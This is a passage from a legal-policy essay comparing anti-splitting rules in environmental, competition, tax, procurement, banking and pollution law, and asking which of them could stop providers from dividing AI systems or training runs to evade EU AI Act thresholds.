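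Paterson calls the new danger "jurisdictional segmentation". An agency no longer needs to split a pipeline project into pieces if it can leave out everything that another authority regulates. Paterson argues from what the law now allows and does not measure damage that agencies have missed. The worry is still plausible, because two of the three segmentation claims that failed after *Seven County* failed for lack of jurisdiction.

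The Supreme Court answered that other authorities would review the separate projects. Kranz and Perls object that the Court offered no evidence for this, and that more of those projects may become exempt from review. Separate reviews could also miss a combined effect even if every authority did its job. If one agency studies a mine's water use and another studies a power plant's, neither may notice that the mine and the plant together would empty the river.

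The burden of a joint review depends heavily on how far the plans have advanced. In Los Angeles, waiting for a review of the whole subway would have held up four useful miles while the authority chose a new route. In Idaho, the Forest Service was already preparing to sell the timber, so it could have studied the road and the sales together with much less speculation. Limiting joint review to parts that are already planned or pending would avoid the worst delays, but it would reward developers for keeping their next stage secret. An agency could reduce that problem by requiring applicants to disclose related plans and reopening the review if they left something out.

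## How European and state law treat divided projects

American federal courts now largely accept an agency's view of where one project ends. The EU's Court of Justice gives authorities less freedom. It has counted a project's parts together because the law's aim required it, even where the text did not mention splitting.

### Which projects need an assessment

The EU's rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), which replaced a 1985 directive. A directive sets out what each member state's own laws must achieve. This one requires authorities to assess any project likely to have significant environmental effects before approving it.

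Annex I lists projects that always need an assessment. They include motorways, long-distance railways, quarries larger than 25 hectares and high-voltage power lines longer than 15 kilometres. Annex II covers a wider range of projects, including smaller quarries, ordinary roads and urban development. Each country decides which of these need an assessment by examining them case by case, setting thresholds, or both.

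When a country makes this choice, the criteria it must consider include the project's location, "the size and design of the whole project", and its cumulation with other existing or approved projects. The cumulation criterion does not mention projects that are only planned. If a developer applies for the first phase of a larger scheme and the second is not yet approved, the authority has to recognise that both phases belong to one project in order to count the second.

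A developer who keeps adding small extensions may also never trigger the automatic assessment, because Annex I covers an extension only if it meets the threshold by itself. A smaller extension falls under Annex II if it may cause significant harm.

### Thresholds that ignored combined effects

In the 1990s Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares, for new forests only above 70, and for land reclamation only above 100. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against all three thresholds.

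One fault was that they considered only size, although planting trees on a living bog destroys it even if the forest is small. The other fault was that many small projects could do serious damage together without anyone assessing them. In the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in County Clare, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of about four hectares each. Bulldozers had levelled the pavement and destroyed archaeological remains, and no authority had required an assessment.

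The 70-hectare forestry threshold already had an aggregation rule, which counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The Court found this inadequate because several developers could plant next to each other and each stay below the threshold. Under the same wording, a single developer could presumably wait three years between plantings to avoid the rule.

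Ireland argued that the European Commission had not shown that anyone had misused the thresholds. The Court answered that the fault was in the wording of the Irish law, so the Commission did not have to wait for damage. Ireland also warned that the cost of assessments would stop farmers cutting turf for their own use. The concern was fair, but Ireland could have met it by setting different thresholds for different kinds of project and location, as the Court suggested.

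The Commission lost its claim about sheep farming because it had not shown that grazing as practised in Ireland was a "project" under the directive. It had shown that the rapid growth in flocks might harm the land, but combined harm was not enough to bring an activity within the law.

The Court of Justice of the EU took a similar view of Austria's thresholds for urban development. A developer wanted to build a hotel, swimming pool and ice rink on 1.55 hectares in Vienna's historic centre, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement*, Austria required an assessment only for projects above 15 hectares and 150,000 square metres. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-575/21* (2023) held that the duty to assess a project cannot depend on size alone, and that a country may not set thresholds so high that they exempt almost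 every project of a certain type.

Changing the law did not solve Ireland's problem. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes regulations that lowered the Irish thresholds for forestry and peat after the 1999 ruling. But in its *June infringements package* (2026), the European Commission announced that it was taking Ireland back to court because significant peat cutting continued without permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026) reports that the national environment agency gave seven local authorities files on 38 such sites in 2024. The Commission says local enforcement is still not happening.

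### A railway, a ring road and a power line

Spain added a second track to a 13.2-kilometre stretch of railway between Las Palmas and Oropesa without an environmental assessment. More than half of the stretch followed a new route around the town of Benicasim. Spain argued that the project was an improvement to an existing line, and that a railway between two neighbouring towns was not a long-distance line. In its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 16 September 2004* (2004), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected both arguments. The stretch was part of a 251-kilometre line from Valencia to Tarragona. If Spain were right, a government could exempt any long railway from the environmental assessment directive by approving it in short sections.

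Madrid's reconstruction of its M-30 ring road is a clearer example of division. The city treated the scheme as 15 separate projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of existing road. The whole scheme far exceeded that length, but only one of the 15 projects did. The city also argued that the directive did not apply, because its lists mention motorways, express roads and roads but not urban roads. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) that an urban road is not exempt just because the lists do not name it.

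The Court repeated its rule from the Irish case that developers and authorities may not defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects, and that projects likely to have significant effects together must not all escape assessment. It told the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 parts belonged together by looking at their geographical proximity, similarities and interactions. The judgment came too late to affect much of the road, which was nearly complete, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*.

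The Court went furthest in *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009). An Italian company planned a power line with about 41 kilometres in Italy and 7.4 in Austria. The Austrian province of Carinthia decided that its part needed no assessment because it was shorter than 15 kilometres. The directive had no express rule on adding lengths across a border, but the Court counted the full 48.4 kilometres, so Austria had to assess the effects of its own section. By contrast, American courts have recently allowed an agency to leave out connected works that another authority regulates.

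### Whether intent matters

None of these rulings required proof that anyone had divided a project to avoid an assessment. Madrid said it had never intended to prevent the directive from applying, and the Court did not investigate that claim. In the railway case, the Court called Spain's good faith irrelevant. Nobody had divided the power line for legal reasons, since it crossed an existing national border.

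In practice, the Court applies an effects test, considering only what the parts do together, rather than a purpose test, which would consider why someone divided them. This can be hard to see because the Court often calls splitting "circumvention", which suggests a deliberate scheme.

However, these cases concerned governments' obligations. When the Court dismissed Spain's good faith, it was deciding whether a member state had broken EU law, not whether to fine a railway company. A court could reasonably ignore motive when ordering an assessment but consider it when punishing someone.

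### California's test for piecemealing

California's Environmental Quality Act requires state and local agencies to study projects that may significantly affect the environment. Its guidelines define a project as the whole of an action. The leading case is *Laurel Heights Improvement Association v. Regents of the University of California*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1988.

The university was moving pharmacy research into a San Francisco building of about 354,000 square feet. A state agency still rented most of the building, so the university's environmental report covered only the space it could use immediately, about 100,000 square feet. But the university had already said it would take over the rest when it became free.

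The court held that a report must cover a future expansion if two conditions are met:

- The expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project.
- It will probably change the scope or nature of the initial project, or its environmental effects.

The university could describe the general effects of using the whole building without knowing what would happen in every room. The court required a new report but let the existing research continue in the meantime.

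This test does not depend on motive. It also covers some projects that would pass the federal test of independent utility, because the first stage of a project can be useful alone and still lead predictably to a second. Later decisions have narrowed the difference between the two tests. In *Banning Ranch Conservancy v. City of Newport Beach* (2012), a California appeals court explained that separate review may be proper when projects have different proponents, serve different purposes or can go ahead independently.

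In June 2025 California exempted more projects from the Act without replacing the *Laurel Heights* test. Assembly Bill 130 exempts housing on urban sites of up to 20 acres (about 8 hectares) if it meets conditions such as compliance with local planning rules. That gives a developer with 35 acres a new reason to present them as two sites. Senate Bill 131 reduces this incentive. If a housing project misses an exemption by a single condition, the agency generally has to study only the effects caused by that condition. The size limit appears to count as such a condition, so a 21-acre project that meets all the others would face much less additional review than before.

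### New York's segmentation rule

Regulations under New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act require an agency to treat the entire set of activities or steps as one action, even if it is deciding on only part of it. The agency may still review a part separately if it gives its reasons and shows that doing so is clearly no less protective of the environment. This puts the burden on the agency that wants to divide the review, whereas challengers in federal court must show that a division was unreasonable.

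The state's handbook for agencies lists questions that can help them detect segmentation. The questions cover whether the parts share a purpose, timing, location, owner or effects, whether they belong to a common plan, whether they depend on each other, and whether approving one commits the agency to the rest. A "yes" to any of these is a reason for concern but doesn't prove segmentation.

New York's courts have been more cautious about combining projects with different owners. In *Long Island Pine Barrens Society v. Planning Board of the Town of Brookhaven* (1992), environmental groups wanted a joint study of 224 proposed developments in a pine forest above an important source of drinking water. The state's highest court refused because the developments shared a location but were not part of a larger plan. In the Irish forestry case, by contrast, the Court of Justice objected because unrelated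 developers could each stay below the threshold.

### A quarry in three phases

Suppose a company wants to develop a 60-hectare quarry in three phases of 20 hectares, all served by the same access road and processing plant. It applies for the first phase now and plans to open the others at three-year intervals. The EU automatically requires an assessment only for quarries larger than 25 hectares. In the table, California and New York are assumed to use the same threshold.

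| Situation | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company plans all three phases from the start | One project of 60 hectares, so assessment is automatic | Must study all three, because the later phases are foreseeable and triple the area | Must study all three, unless the agency shows that separate reviews protect the environment as well |
| The company plans only the first phase, then buys more land | First phase separate, but counted when the authority considers the next | First phase probably separate; later reviews include combined effects | First phase probably separate; later reviews include related effects |
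| Three unrelated companies open neighbouring quarries | The quarries must not all escape if their combined effects are likely to be significant | Probably separate projects, but combined effects can require a full study | Probably separate without a common plan |

In the first situation, the company's best argument under EU law is that the later phases are extensions, each below 25 hectares. That argument would be reasonable if the company had decided to expand after the first phase opened. It is much weaker when the same business plan covers all 60 hectares, because the Court would probably compare the phases to the short sections of the Spanish railway. Under the federal independent utility test, the company would have a better chance of having the first phase reviewed separately if a 20-hectare quarry could make a profit alone.

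*Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of the Court's rulings, includes several on projects that need more than one approval. Under these rulings, the authority must normally assess the effects before the main decision, as soon as it can identify them. If a significant effect becomes apparent only later, it must carry out an assessment then. A University of Copenhagen note on the Vienna hotel case, *MRF 2023.96* (2023), adds that permits for individual works within a larger urban project conflict with the directive. A company therefore should not be able to start one phase while the authority is still deciding whether the whole scheme needs an assessment.

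If the company leaves out the later phases, the authority may not know about them, but neighbours can help by supplying the missing information. A judgment of March 2025, which Irish Legal News' *ECJ* describes, sets out when information from third parties obliges an authority to ask the developer for more. A neighbour who found the 60-hectare plan in an investor brochure could try to use that rule.

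### How far the reasoning could extend to the AI Act

The Court has not yet had to decide what counts as one high-risk AI system. When it does, it will probably read the relevant provisions in light of their context and the law's purpose, as it did in the environmental cases. The AI Act's stated purposes include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

The railway and power line cases are the most useful precedents for the AI Act because the categories at issue in them, like the Act's, were set by EU law. The Court counted the parts of each project together under Annex I of the environmental directive without changing the annex's wording or figures. The Irish and Viennese cases are less useful because the Court was testing national thresholds against a directive that ranked above them, and there is no higher directive to test the AI Act's categories against.

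The Court could likewise treat a CV parser and the ranker that uses its data as one system. The Act does not specify how many systems a hiring tool contains, just as the directive did not specify how to measure a power line that crosses a border. If the Court took this approach, the Commission's combined-system rule would rest on the Act itself, not only on guidance. The Court also tends to read exceptions narrowly, which supports the Commission's narrow reading of the Article 6(3) exemption. In a case about projects that a parliament had approved by law, it interpreted an exemption restrictively because the exemption limited the directive's scope.

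The power line case could also matter for compute thresholds. Two companies that each do part of a model's training resemble two countries that each host part of a line. The Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, which the Court could read as including both companies' work. The Court would still have to decide which company owed the duties. That was easier for the power line, because each country could assess its own section.

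There are good arguments against going much further. The environmental directive begins with a general duty to assess projects likely to have significant effects, and the Court used that duty to interpret its lists of projects. The AI Act has no general duty to treat every harmful system as high-risk, and Annex III is exhaustive. Legislators also wanted to support innovation and limit the heaviest duties to a small group of systems, so the Act's purpose does not always favour a broader reading.

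The Court has recognised this kind of limit in environmental law. Campaigners wanted an assessment when Brussels Airport renewed its operating permit, but the renewal involved no physical works. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* quotes the Court's answer that a purposive interpretation cannot disregard "the clearly expressed intention of the legislature". The result was different when Belgium extended the lives of two nuclear power stations by ten years, because the extension required €700 million of upgrades. The Court treated the extension and the upgrades as one project.

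Purposive reasoning therefore works better against splitting than against relabelling. A court that treats a parser and a ranker as one system is deciding how much of a product belongs to a use already on the list, whereas a court that classed fraud detection as credit scoring would be overruling legislators, who expressly left it out. In intermediate cases, the Court could read a general term broadly, as it did when it counted a city ring road as a road. For example, it could decide that scoring a self-employed plumber's business account evaluates a natural person.

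The Act's reliance on intended purpose is another limit, but it does not make motive relevant again, because a provider's reason for dividing a product is different from the use it specifies for the product. The Court could ignore the reason, as it did in Madrid, and still need evidence that the provider meant the parts to be used together for hiring.

Fines raise a further objection, because companies must be able to foresee what the law will punish. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects this principle for criminal penalties, and the Court has applied it to competition fines. The principle does not require the text of a law to settle every case. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2008), the Court upheld a cartel fine, rejecting the complaint that the fining rules were too vague, and accepted that court decisions can help make a rule clear enough.

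The first provider challenged over such an arrangement could fairly argue that it had no warning in Article 6(3) that exempt modules might become high-risk in combination. That is a good reason not to fine it for an honest mistake, but a weaker reason to let it keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements. Article 80 is suitable here because an authority can order compliance without fining the provider. After a Court ruling, the next provider to use the same arrangement would find it much harder to argue that the law was unclear.

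## Rules against splitting in competition, tax, procurement and banking law

In several other fields, the legislation itself contains a rule against splitting, so companies know about it in advance. These rules differ mainly in what the authority has to prove and how far back it can look.

### Digital platforms

The closest existing rule for software is in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough and runs a platform service that, in each of the last three years, had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

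Article 13, which appears in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service to get around these thresholds. If the Commission suspects a company has done this, it can demand information. It can also designate the company as a gatekeeper despite the split.

The European Commission does not appear to have accused any company of breaking this rule. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Act's first years, lists six non-compliance cases, none under Article 13. The absence of cases is weak evidence that the ban deters anyone, because platforms of this size are hard to divide anyway. People join a social network because their friends are on it, so splitting the network would destroy much of its value.

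Article 13 played a small part in a dispute over Apple's app stores. Apple told the Commission that its stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV were five separate services, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The Commission treated all five as one service, which brought the smaller stores under the gatekeeper duties too.

In July 2026 the EU's General Court (2026) upheld that decision. Apple had shown that people visit the stores at different rates and download different kinds of apps. The judges thought this evidence was about the devices, since developers and customers use every store for the same purpose, to sell and obtain apps. They also accepted evidence that Apple marketed all five stores under one brand and applied similar rules in each.

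The Court mentioned Article 13 only as a further reason to let the Commission consider every relevant fact. It did not find that Apple had divided anything to avoid the rules. The Commission won by showing what the stores were for, and did not have to prove why Apple had presented them separately. The Commission had accepted that Apple's operating systems were separate services, because the Act defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* describes the judgment as another sign of the Court's deference to the Commission.

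A company that splits a service to stay below the thresholds may still have it designated, because the European Commission can investigate and designate services below them, as it did with the iPad's operating system in 2024. Companies can also have a designation removed legitimately. In 2025 the Commission removed Facebook Marketplace's designation because the service no longer met the thresholds, after Meta had taken steps to stop businesses from selling to consumers there.

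### Businesses divided to avoid VAT

In the UK, a business must register for value-added tax (VAT) once its taxable sales exceed £90,000 in a year. Suppose a couple run a pub. One sells £80,000 of drinks a year, and the other sells £60,000 of food. Neither has to register, although the pub's sales total £140,000.

The *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Schedule 1* lets the tax authority, HMRC, direct that a couple who trade separately count as a single business. HMRC's staff manual, *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, sets out three conditions. Each person must make taxable sales, those sales must form part of a wider activity, and the total must be high enough to require VAT registration. HMRC must also consider how closely the people are linked financially, economically and organisationally. If the couple shared premises and a bank account, this would count against them.

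Until 1997, HMRC's predecessor also had to be satisfied that avoiding VAT was one of the main reasons for the division. Parliament removed that condition, so HMRC can now act against the couple even if they separated the kitchen from the bar for some other reason. The couple can appeal, but a tribunal may overturn the direction only if HMRC could not reasonably have been satisfied that there were grounds for it.

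In return, the direction applies only from its own date or later. If the pub's prices included 20% VAT, registration would cost the couple up to about £23,000 a year, less the VAT on their purchases. If HMRC took three years to find them, they would keep all the tax they had saved in that time. After the direction, each of them is liable for the whole tax bill. If they then hand the bed-and-breakfast rooms to a cousin, HMRC can add the cousin to the direction from the day the cousin began trading or the day the combined business became liable to register, whichever is later.

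HMRC can also seek tax for earlier periods by arguing that there was only ever one business, but this is much harder because it has to prove that as a fact. HMRC admits that it has lost such cases because it lacked the information to refute even weak arguments. According to HMRC, tribunals in these cases also give a lot of weight to whether the traders meant to run separate businesses.

### Public contracts

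Public bodies in the EU must advertise large contracts so that companies across the Union can compete for them. An official who wants to hire a favourite supplier may be tempted to split a large contract into several small ones to avoid advertising it.

The EU's 2014 procurement directive combines a purpose test with an effects test. An authority may not choose a method of valuing a contract in order to avoid the rules. It also may not divide a purchase with the effect of avoiding them, unless objective reasons justify the division. For regular purchases, such as office supplies, the authority must estimate the value over 12 months.

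The German municipality of Niedernhausen hired architects in stages to renovate a community hall, partly because of its budget. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice counted the stages together because the work had a single economic and technical function. A limited budget may explain why a town builds in stages, but the town can still add up the architects' fees.

The directive encourages authorities to divide contracts into lots so that smaller companies can bid. The authority normally has to value all the lots together, though it may leave out some small ones worth up to 20% of the total. It can therefore divide the work for good reasons without gaining an exemption.

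American federal law relies more on purpose. It forbids agencies to split a purchase above a threshold, now generally $350,000, in order to use simpler buying procedures. Suppose an agency buys $250,000 of laptops in March and another $250,000 of them in June. The split looks deliberate if officials knew in March that they would need both batches, but probably not if the agency unexpectedly hired more staff in May.

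### Mergers arranged to avoid notification

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. The basic threshold is a little over $130 million. Under a federal rule, the authorities disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid these requirements, and look at the substance of the deal.

In March 2016, Toshiba split the sale of its medical equipment business to Canon. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left no time for merger reviews. A newly created company bought the voting shares for about $900, and Canon paid roughly $6.1 billion for other rights, including an option on those shares. The US government sued in 2019, and Toshiba and Canon settled for $5 million in total. The purpose of this arrangement was unusually easy to infer, because the new company had little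 apparent function except to hold the shares while the authorities reviewed the deal. The penalty was less than 0.1% of the price, so it may not deter another seller that urgently needs cash.

Other merger rules apply regardless of purpose. The United States generally adds together assets that a buyer acquires from the same seller within 180 days. The EU treats deals between the same parties within two years as one merger. These rules are easy to apply, but they add a time limit that a buyer could wait out. If the buyer completed the second purchase on day 181, the American authorities would have to rely on the purpose rule.

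### Cash deposits and the difficulty of proving purpose

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add up a customer's transactions on the same business day if they know about them. Because they count only one day, a customer could deposit $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday without a report. Congress therefore made it a crime to split transactions into smaller amounts to evade the report, which is known as "structuring".

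In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report a payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under that amount.

Ratzlaf knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. But the law punished only "willful" violations, and the Court decided 5–4 that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people may have less sinister reasons for keeping deposits small, such as fear that a bank's report will attract burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

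Congress changed the law within months. Prosecutors no longer have to show that defendants knew structuring was a crime, but they must still prove that defendants knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it, so a series of small deposits is not an offence in itself.

The later history of the law shows the opposite danger. The tax authorities seized money from small businesses largely because of their pattern of deposits. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general found that the money appeared to come from lawful sources in about nine out of ten sampled cases. Some businesses had ordinary reasons for their deposits, such as an insurance policy that covered only $10,000 of cash on the premises. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money from illegal sources or money structured to conceal another crime. A cluster of amounts just below a threshold is a good reason to investigate, but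 much weaker evidence of a particular person's motive.

### Adding up pollution from one site

The US Clean Air Act's "major source" thresholds, where factories bunch, would be easy to avoid if a company could count each chimney separately. Federal rules prevent this by treating equipment as one source when it meets three conditions:

- The same person controls it.
- It stands on the same site or on adjacent sites.
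- It belongs to the same broad industrial group.

If a car factory's paint shop and assembly line each emit 60 tons of a pollutant a year, the factory emits 120 tons, regardless of why the company built them separately.

People still argue about the conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once counted a Michigan gas plant together with about 100 wells spread over 43 square miles, because they worked as one operation. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, so functional links could not make distant wells adjacent. The ruling makes the rule more predictable, but it also lets a company have one operation counted as several by spreading it out.

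A company might also expand one site through a series of small projects. The EPA adds such projects together if they are substantially related, technically or economically. It presumes that projects three or more years apart are unrelated unless evidence shows otherwise.

### The turbines powering xAI's data centres

A lawsuit over gas turbines near Memphis, Tennessee, tests whether a company can avoid pollution permits by classifying its equipment as temporary or mobile, which is closer to relabelling than to splitting. The AI company xAI, which SpaceX now owns, uses the turbines to power its data centres. At xAI's first Memphis site, the county health department accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit for up to a year. In July 2025, the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

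The lawsuit concerns 27 turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which power a second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary on 14 April 2026, alleging that they installed and ran the turbines between August and December 2025 without the necessary permits or the best available pollution controls (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The facility allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

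xAI argued that the turbines are "mobile sources" and so exempt from these permits. There is a sensible idea behind such exemptions, since a generator that spends three weeks on a building site should not need the same permit as a power station. Federal rules generally stop treating a portable engine as mobile once it has stayed in one place for more than 12 months. A company cannot restart the clock by swapping in another engine to do the same job. It is disputed whether turbines qualify for this treatment at all.

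In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's air permit suit against xAI, arguing that the NAACP could not pursue it over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

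On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying that the US military relies on xAI's Grok model for targeting.

In the October ruling, the judge rejected xAI's label but has not decided whether the company broke the law. The NAACP still has to prove its case, and a higher court could disagree about the exemption. Even if the NAACP wins, the decision will come after the pollution it alleges took place in 2025.

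### How the rules compare

The table counts rules with a fixed period, such as the 180-day rule for mergers, as effects tests.

| Rule | Purpose or effects test | Aggregation | Look-back period | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Purpose, but the Commission can treat services as one without proving it | Commission decides case by case | None for the split; thresholds cover three years | Commission must justify treating the services as one |
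| UK VAT direction | Effects, based on links between the businesses | Discretionary | None; applies from the direction's date | HMRC must have reasonable grounds; traders must show on appeal that it had none |
| EU public contracts | Effects, with a purpose test for valuation methods | Automatic | 12 months for regular purchases | Challenger shows that the parts belong together; authority justifies dividing them |
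| US public contracts | Purpose | No automatic aggregation under the ban | None fixed | Challenger must show why the agency divided the purchase |
| US mergers, avoidance rule | Purpose | Follows once purpose is proved | None fixed | Government |
| US mergers, repeated asset purchases | Effects | Automatic | 180 days | Government shows that the purchases fall within the rule |
| EU mergers, repeated deals | Effects | Automatic | Two years | Commission shows that the deals fall within the rule |
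| US cash reports | Effects | Automatic if the bank knows about the transactions | One business day | Government shows that the bank knew |
| US crime of structuring cash | Purpose | None needed | None fixed | Prosecutors, beyond reasonable doubt |
| US Clean Air Act | Effects | Automatic for one site; related projects also count together | Projects three or more years apart presumed unrelated | Government or private plaintiff |

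## Which anti-splitting rules would work for AI

There is no record of cases to show how well any of these rules would stop developers from splitting AI systems. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, listed ways for companies to obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its aims, but found little documentation of companies doing so. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns of high-risk systems "fragmented, modularised, or rebranded" to avoid legal thresholds, though it argues from incentives and reports no cases. The next best thing is to try the rules on invented examples. No court has decided a case like these, so the results are predictions:

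- A vendor sells the earlier hiring tool without a ranker, as separate modules that customers can connect: a parser, a licence check, a scheduler, and a search page that puts licensed applicants first, sorted by years of experience.
- A bank handles personal loan applications with four agents from different vendors. One reads bank statements and another looks for signs of fraud. A general office agent uses their reports to decide which applications a loan officer sees first, and a calendar agent books calls. None of the vendors sells credit scoring, but applicants at the bottom of the queue may wait for weeks or give up.
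- One company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second continues the training with 2.5 × 10^24. As before, the total is above the EU's threshold, but probably neither company is responsible for a model above it.

| Rule | Hiring tool | Lending agents | Model trained in stages | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent utility | Misses it | Misses them | Depends on which stage it examines | Harmless add-ons that work with only one product |
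| Joint output | Catches it | Catches all but the calendar agent | Catches it | Trivial changes to a model |
| Foreseeable later phases | Catches it only if the vendor releases it in planned stages | Could catch almost any agent | Catches it if the first company expected the second stage | Planned features that never appear |
| Common control | Catches it | Misses them | Catches it only if the companies are related | Unrelated products of one large group |
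| Purpose test | Catches it only with evidence of motive | Misses them | Catches it only with evidence of motive | Companies that dropped a risky feature because of the rules |
| Presumption that parts sold or run together are one system | Catches it | Catches them if the bank has to answer | Catches it if the companies cooperated | Ordinary software bundles, until the vendor explains them |

### Why independent utility excuses too much

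A road that stops in the middle of a field is useless, so it makes sense to ask whether one section of a highway would be worth building alone. Most software components would pass that test, including the hiring vendor's parser and scheduler. The bank's four agents would pass too, because each has customers who use none of the other three. Both arrangements would therefore be allowed, although they affect applicants just as a single product would.

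A stricter version could depend on how customers use a module. If 190 of a parser's 200 customers also run the vendor's search page, the parser hardly has a separate market. A vendor could not meet this version by finding a few token customers. But it would still measure the wrong thing, because almost all of those customers may also use the scheduler, which has no effect on who gets an interview. And having ten customers who use the parser alone does not protect people who apply to the other 190.

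A dispute about facial recognition shows the same problem. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clearview AI, an American company, answered regulators who said it violated people's privacy. Clearview argued that its algorithm was neutral because it was technically separate from its database of embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces). The algorithm probably did have independent utility, since it could have compared other photographs, but Clearview could still identify people in the database by running the two together. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

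For the model trained in stages, the result depends on which stage is tested. The first company's stage passes because the base model is useful alone, but the second stage fails because it can't happen without the base model. If that one-way dependence were enough to join the two stages, everyone who fine-tunes a published model would be part of the original developer's project, even a student who spends an afternoon on it.

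Independent utility is more useful as evidence that a vendor had an honest reason for dividing a product. If a parser has sold well by itself since 2019, its vendor did not create it to avoid the AI Act. That should count in the vendor's favour when an authority considers a fine, but it doesn't show that the complete tool is safe to leave untested.

### Where a joint-output test should stop

A joint-output test measures the combined effect of the parts on a decision. The combined-system rule in the European Commission's draft guidelines is one such test. It covers the modules that together produce the recruiter's shortlist, but not the scheduler.

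It is hard to decide where to stop, because the recruiter would also see no shortlist without a database, an operating system and a login page. A tester could run 1,000 old applications through the tool, replace one module with a comparable product, run them again, and count how many people join or leave the shortlist. A different parser might change 40 results, while a different login page should change none. Replacing a module would show more than switching it off, because almost any tool breaks when a part is missing. The test would take time, so authorities would probably save it for disputed cases.

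In the bank's case, the test treats the three agents that determine the queue as one system. It doesn't settle whether ordering loan applications counts as evaluating creditworthiness, which is the use on the high-risk list. An anti-splitting rule can set how much of an arrangement an authority examines, but the authority still has to decide whether the whole arrangement falls under a use on the list.

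*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, interprets the Commission's draft much more broadly, saying the wording on linked actions could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That seems to go too far, because the Act regulates models separately from systems, but the draft's loose wording on agents encourages this kind of reading.

The test works badly for models because every stage of training affects the output, so the student's afternoon of training would count too. A numerical rule is better. The EU could add up all training on the same weights, whoever did it, and ignore small additions. The 15% floor that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for American law would catch the second company, whose share is 31%.

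A floor would miss small changes with large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics. The fine-tuning always took less than 10% of the compute used to train the original model, but they conclude that it can still have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. The Commission would therefore still need its power to put a model in the higher tier because of what the model can do.

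### Later phases, ownership and motive

The rule on foreseeable later phases suits projects that are hard to undo. A highway's first section limits where the next can go, but a software vendor can usually add or remove a feature in a few weeks. The law can wait until a ranking feature is ready and require a new classification then. If a public product plan were enough to make today's parser high-risk, the vendor would pay to test something it might never sell, or stop publishing its plans. For agents, the rule would exclude almost no combination, because almost any agent can foreseeably work with almost any other.

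A rule that counts planned future work fits training runs well, because companies budget for them well in advance. If one company knew another would continue its training run, it could add the other's planned compute to its own estimate. The EU already requires a provider to give notice once it knows its own model will cross the threshold. Extending that duty to a partner's agreed work would add little work for the provider.

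Common control is the easiest rule to apply, because company accounts usually show who owns whom. It would stop the hiring vendor from selling the parser through one company and the search page through another. On its own, though, it would treat a large group's payroll software, video game and hiring tool as one system. Common control should only prevent a vendor from arguing that the parts are separate because different companies made them. The authority would still have to show that the parts work together.

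Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, discuss a related approach in California and New York, whose laws on advanced models tie duties partly to the developer's size. Under such a law, a large developer gains less from splitting its products. But the paper points out that these laws may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

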